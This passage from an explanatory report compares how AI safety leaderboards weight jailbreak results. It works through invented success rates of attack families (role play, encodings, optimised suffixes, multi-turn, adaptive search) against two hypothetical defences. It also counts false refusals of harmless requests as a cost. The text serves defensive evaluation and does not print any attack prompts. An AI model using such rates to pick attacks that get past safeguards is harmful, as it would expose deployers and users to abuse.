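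However, the formula sets no minimum for safety. A model with perfect capability and a safety score of 0.6 gets 0.72, more than either of the other two. The formula also doesn't account for uneven resistance to attacks, because it uses scores already averaged over datasets. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first in the first release despite doing poorly on a test of whether attackers can extract its hidden instructions. Each quarter the operators draw a new sample of the datasets, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test but also changes the weights, so an unchanged model's score can move.

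| Leaderboard | Weights | Attack types | Uncertainty shown | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Each variant that reaches 75% in any domain counts once | Static only | Intervals on counts, lower limits on costs | Not scored |
| AILuminate, safety | All violating answers count equally | Requests without jailbreaks | Wide grade bands | Not scored |
| AILuminate, jailbreak | Eleven attacks, about equal | Published only for all systems together | Judge error rates | Not scored |
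| PandaBench | Equal for each attack method | Full table published | None beside the averages | Usefulness shown separately |
| Scale AI | Each high-harm answer counts once | Given only to developers | Margin beside each count | Not scored |
| Libra-Leaderboard | Average over datasets, then balanced with capability | One of four kinds of safety test | None beside the scores | Part of the safety score |

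A and B tie under FAR.AI's rule and get the same grade under AILuminate's. PandaBench's rule puts B narrowly ahead, while Scale AI's puts A clearly ahead. Most of the leaderboards also don't count false refusals. Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

### One number or a profile

A single number helps buyers decide whether to sign a contract, since few of them can read a table of tau values. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons said the aim was grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". FAR.AI's announcement suggests that governments could require its minimum standard in public purchasing, which needs a clear pass or fail. A fixed rule for combining results also limits vendors' ability to advertise only their best results, such as the top five cells in a table of twenty.

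A profile, which gives a separate result for each attack type, is useful because buyers face different attackers. A bank whose AI agent can move money cares about prompt injection and persistent attackers, while a school may care mostly about what pupils type in directly. A single score weights the attack types the same way for both. A profile also shows developers what to fix.

The best objection to profiles is that a public table of which attacks work on which model is useful to attackers. FAR.AI, MLCommons and Scale AI all withhold some details for this reason. But a buyer needs only the success rate for each broad family of attacks, which reveals much less than the prompts. MLCommons already publishes these rates for its eight models combined, and expects to publish more for individual systems once it can attach margins of error. Until then, operators could share profiles with buyers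 in confidence, as Scale AI did with developers.

A single number is easiest to defend when it answers one stated question, such as whether any tested attack family succeeds more than half the time. A fails that test and B passes. Evaluators can give that answer first and the profile directly below it, so that readers with a different question don't have to rely on someone else's weights.

### A report on defences A and B

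The company's report should begin by stating that it estimates, for each attack family, the chance that one attempt succeeds against the company's model on requests like those in its test list. It should then state the budget and give a written definition of success. It should also give the judge's error rates for each family, measured on a sample of answers that people have labelled.

A full report should state how many different requests the attempts are based on. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the MLCommons benchmark, warns against "bulking", where testers apply many attack tactics to a few prompts and present the number of combinations as the sample size. The jailbreak benchmark has 2,904 combinations of request and attack for each model, but only 264 different requests, or 24 per hazard.

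The main table gives each family's rate with a 95% interval. The intervals below use Wilson's method, as FAR.AI does. For x successes in n attempts, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

| Attack family (invented data) | Attempts per defence | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 500 | 20% | 1% (0.4% to 2.3%) | 15% (12% to 18%) |
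| Role play | 200 | 60% | 5% (3% to 9%) | 20% (15% to 26%) |
| Encodings | 100 | 50% | 10% (6% to 17%) | 20% (13% to 29%) |
| Optimised suffixes | 100 | 40% | 5% (2% to 11%) | 25% (18% to 34%) |
| Multi-turn | 50 | 80% | 60% (46% to 72%) | 30% (19% to 44%) |
| Adaptive search | 50 | 90% | 80% (67% to 89%) | 40% (28% to 54%) |

The report then gives the summaries, the weights used and the reason for them. In this example, each attack family gets a weight of one sixth because the company has no records of the attacks it will face. The company also needs false refusal rates. Suppose it tests the model with each defence on 500 everyday requests and 500 harmless requests that look dangerous.

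| Summary (invented data) | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Family average, equal weights | 26.8% | 25.0% |
| Worst family, adaptive search | 80% | 40% |
| tau, in log-odds | 2.18 (1.4 to 5.5) | 0.41 (0.2 to 1.1) |
| 95% prediction interval, new family | 0.02% to 99% | 8% to 51% |
| Everyday requests blocked | 1% (0.4% to 2.3%) | 2% (1.1% to 3.6%) |
| Harmless but dangerous-looking requests blocked | 7% (5% to 10%) | 12% (9% to 15%) |

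The prediction intervals need a warning beside them that they assume a new attack resembles the old ones.

The report should then state the uncertainty in the comparison. B's lead on the family average is 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 7. B leads in about 76% of resamples of the attempts and 60% of resamples of the families. It falls behind if the testers leave out either multi-turn attacks or adaptive search. The break-even weight for those two families together is about 30%, with an interval from 20% to 39%. B also blocks more of the harmless requests that look dangerous, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

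These results support a claim such as "In our tests, A let through 1% to 10% of static attacks and 60% to 80% of interactive ones. B let through 15% to 25% of static attacks and 30% to 40% of interactive ones. On average, B let through a smaller share of attacks than A if interactive attacks get more than about 30% of the weight."

The results do not support the claim that "Defence A stops 90% of attacks". A stopped 900 of the 1,000 attempts, but half of those attempts were direct requests. Nor do the results support the claim that "No attack succeeds against B more than 40% of the time". The true rate for adaptive search could be as high as 54%, a larger budget could raise it, and the testers tried only six attack families.

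"B is safer than A" is also too strong as a general claim, but the company can still choose between them and defend its choice. For an agent with access to hacking tools, it might write: "We chose B because we expect skilled and persistent attackers. We accept that B lets through about fifteen times as many direct requests as A and blocks more harmless ones."
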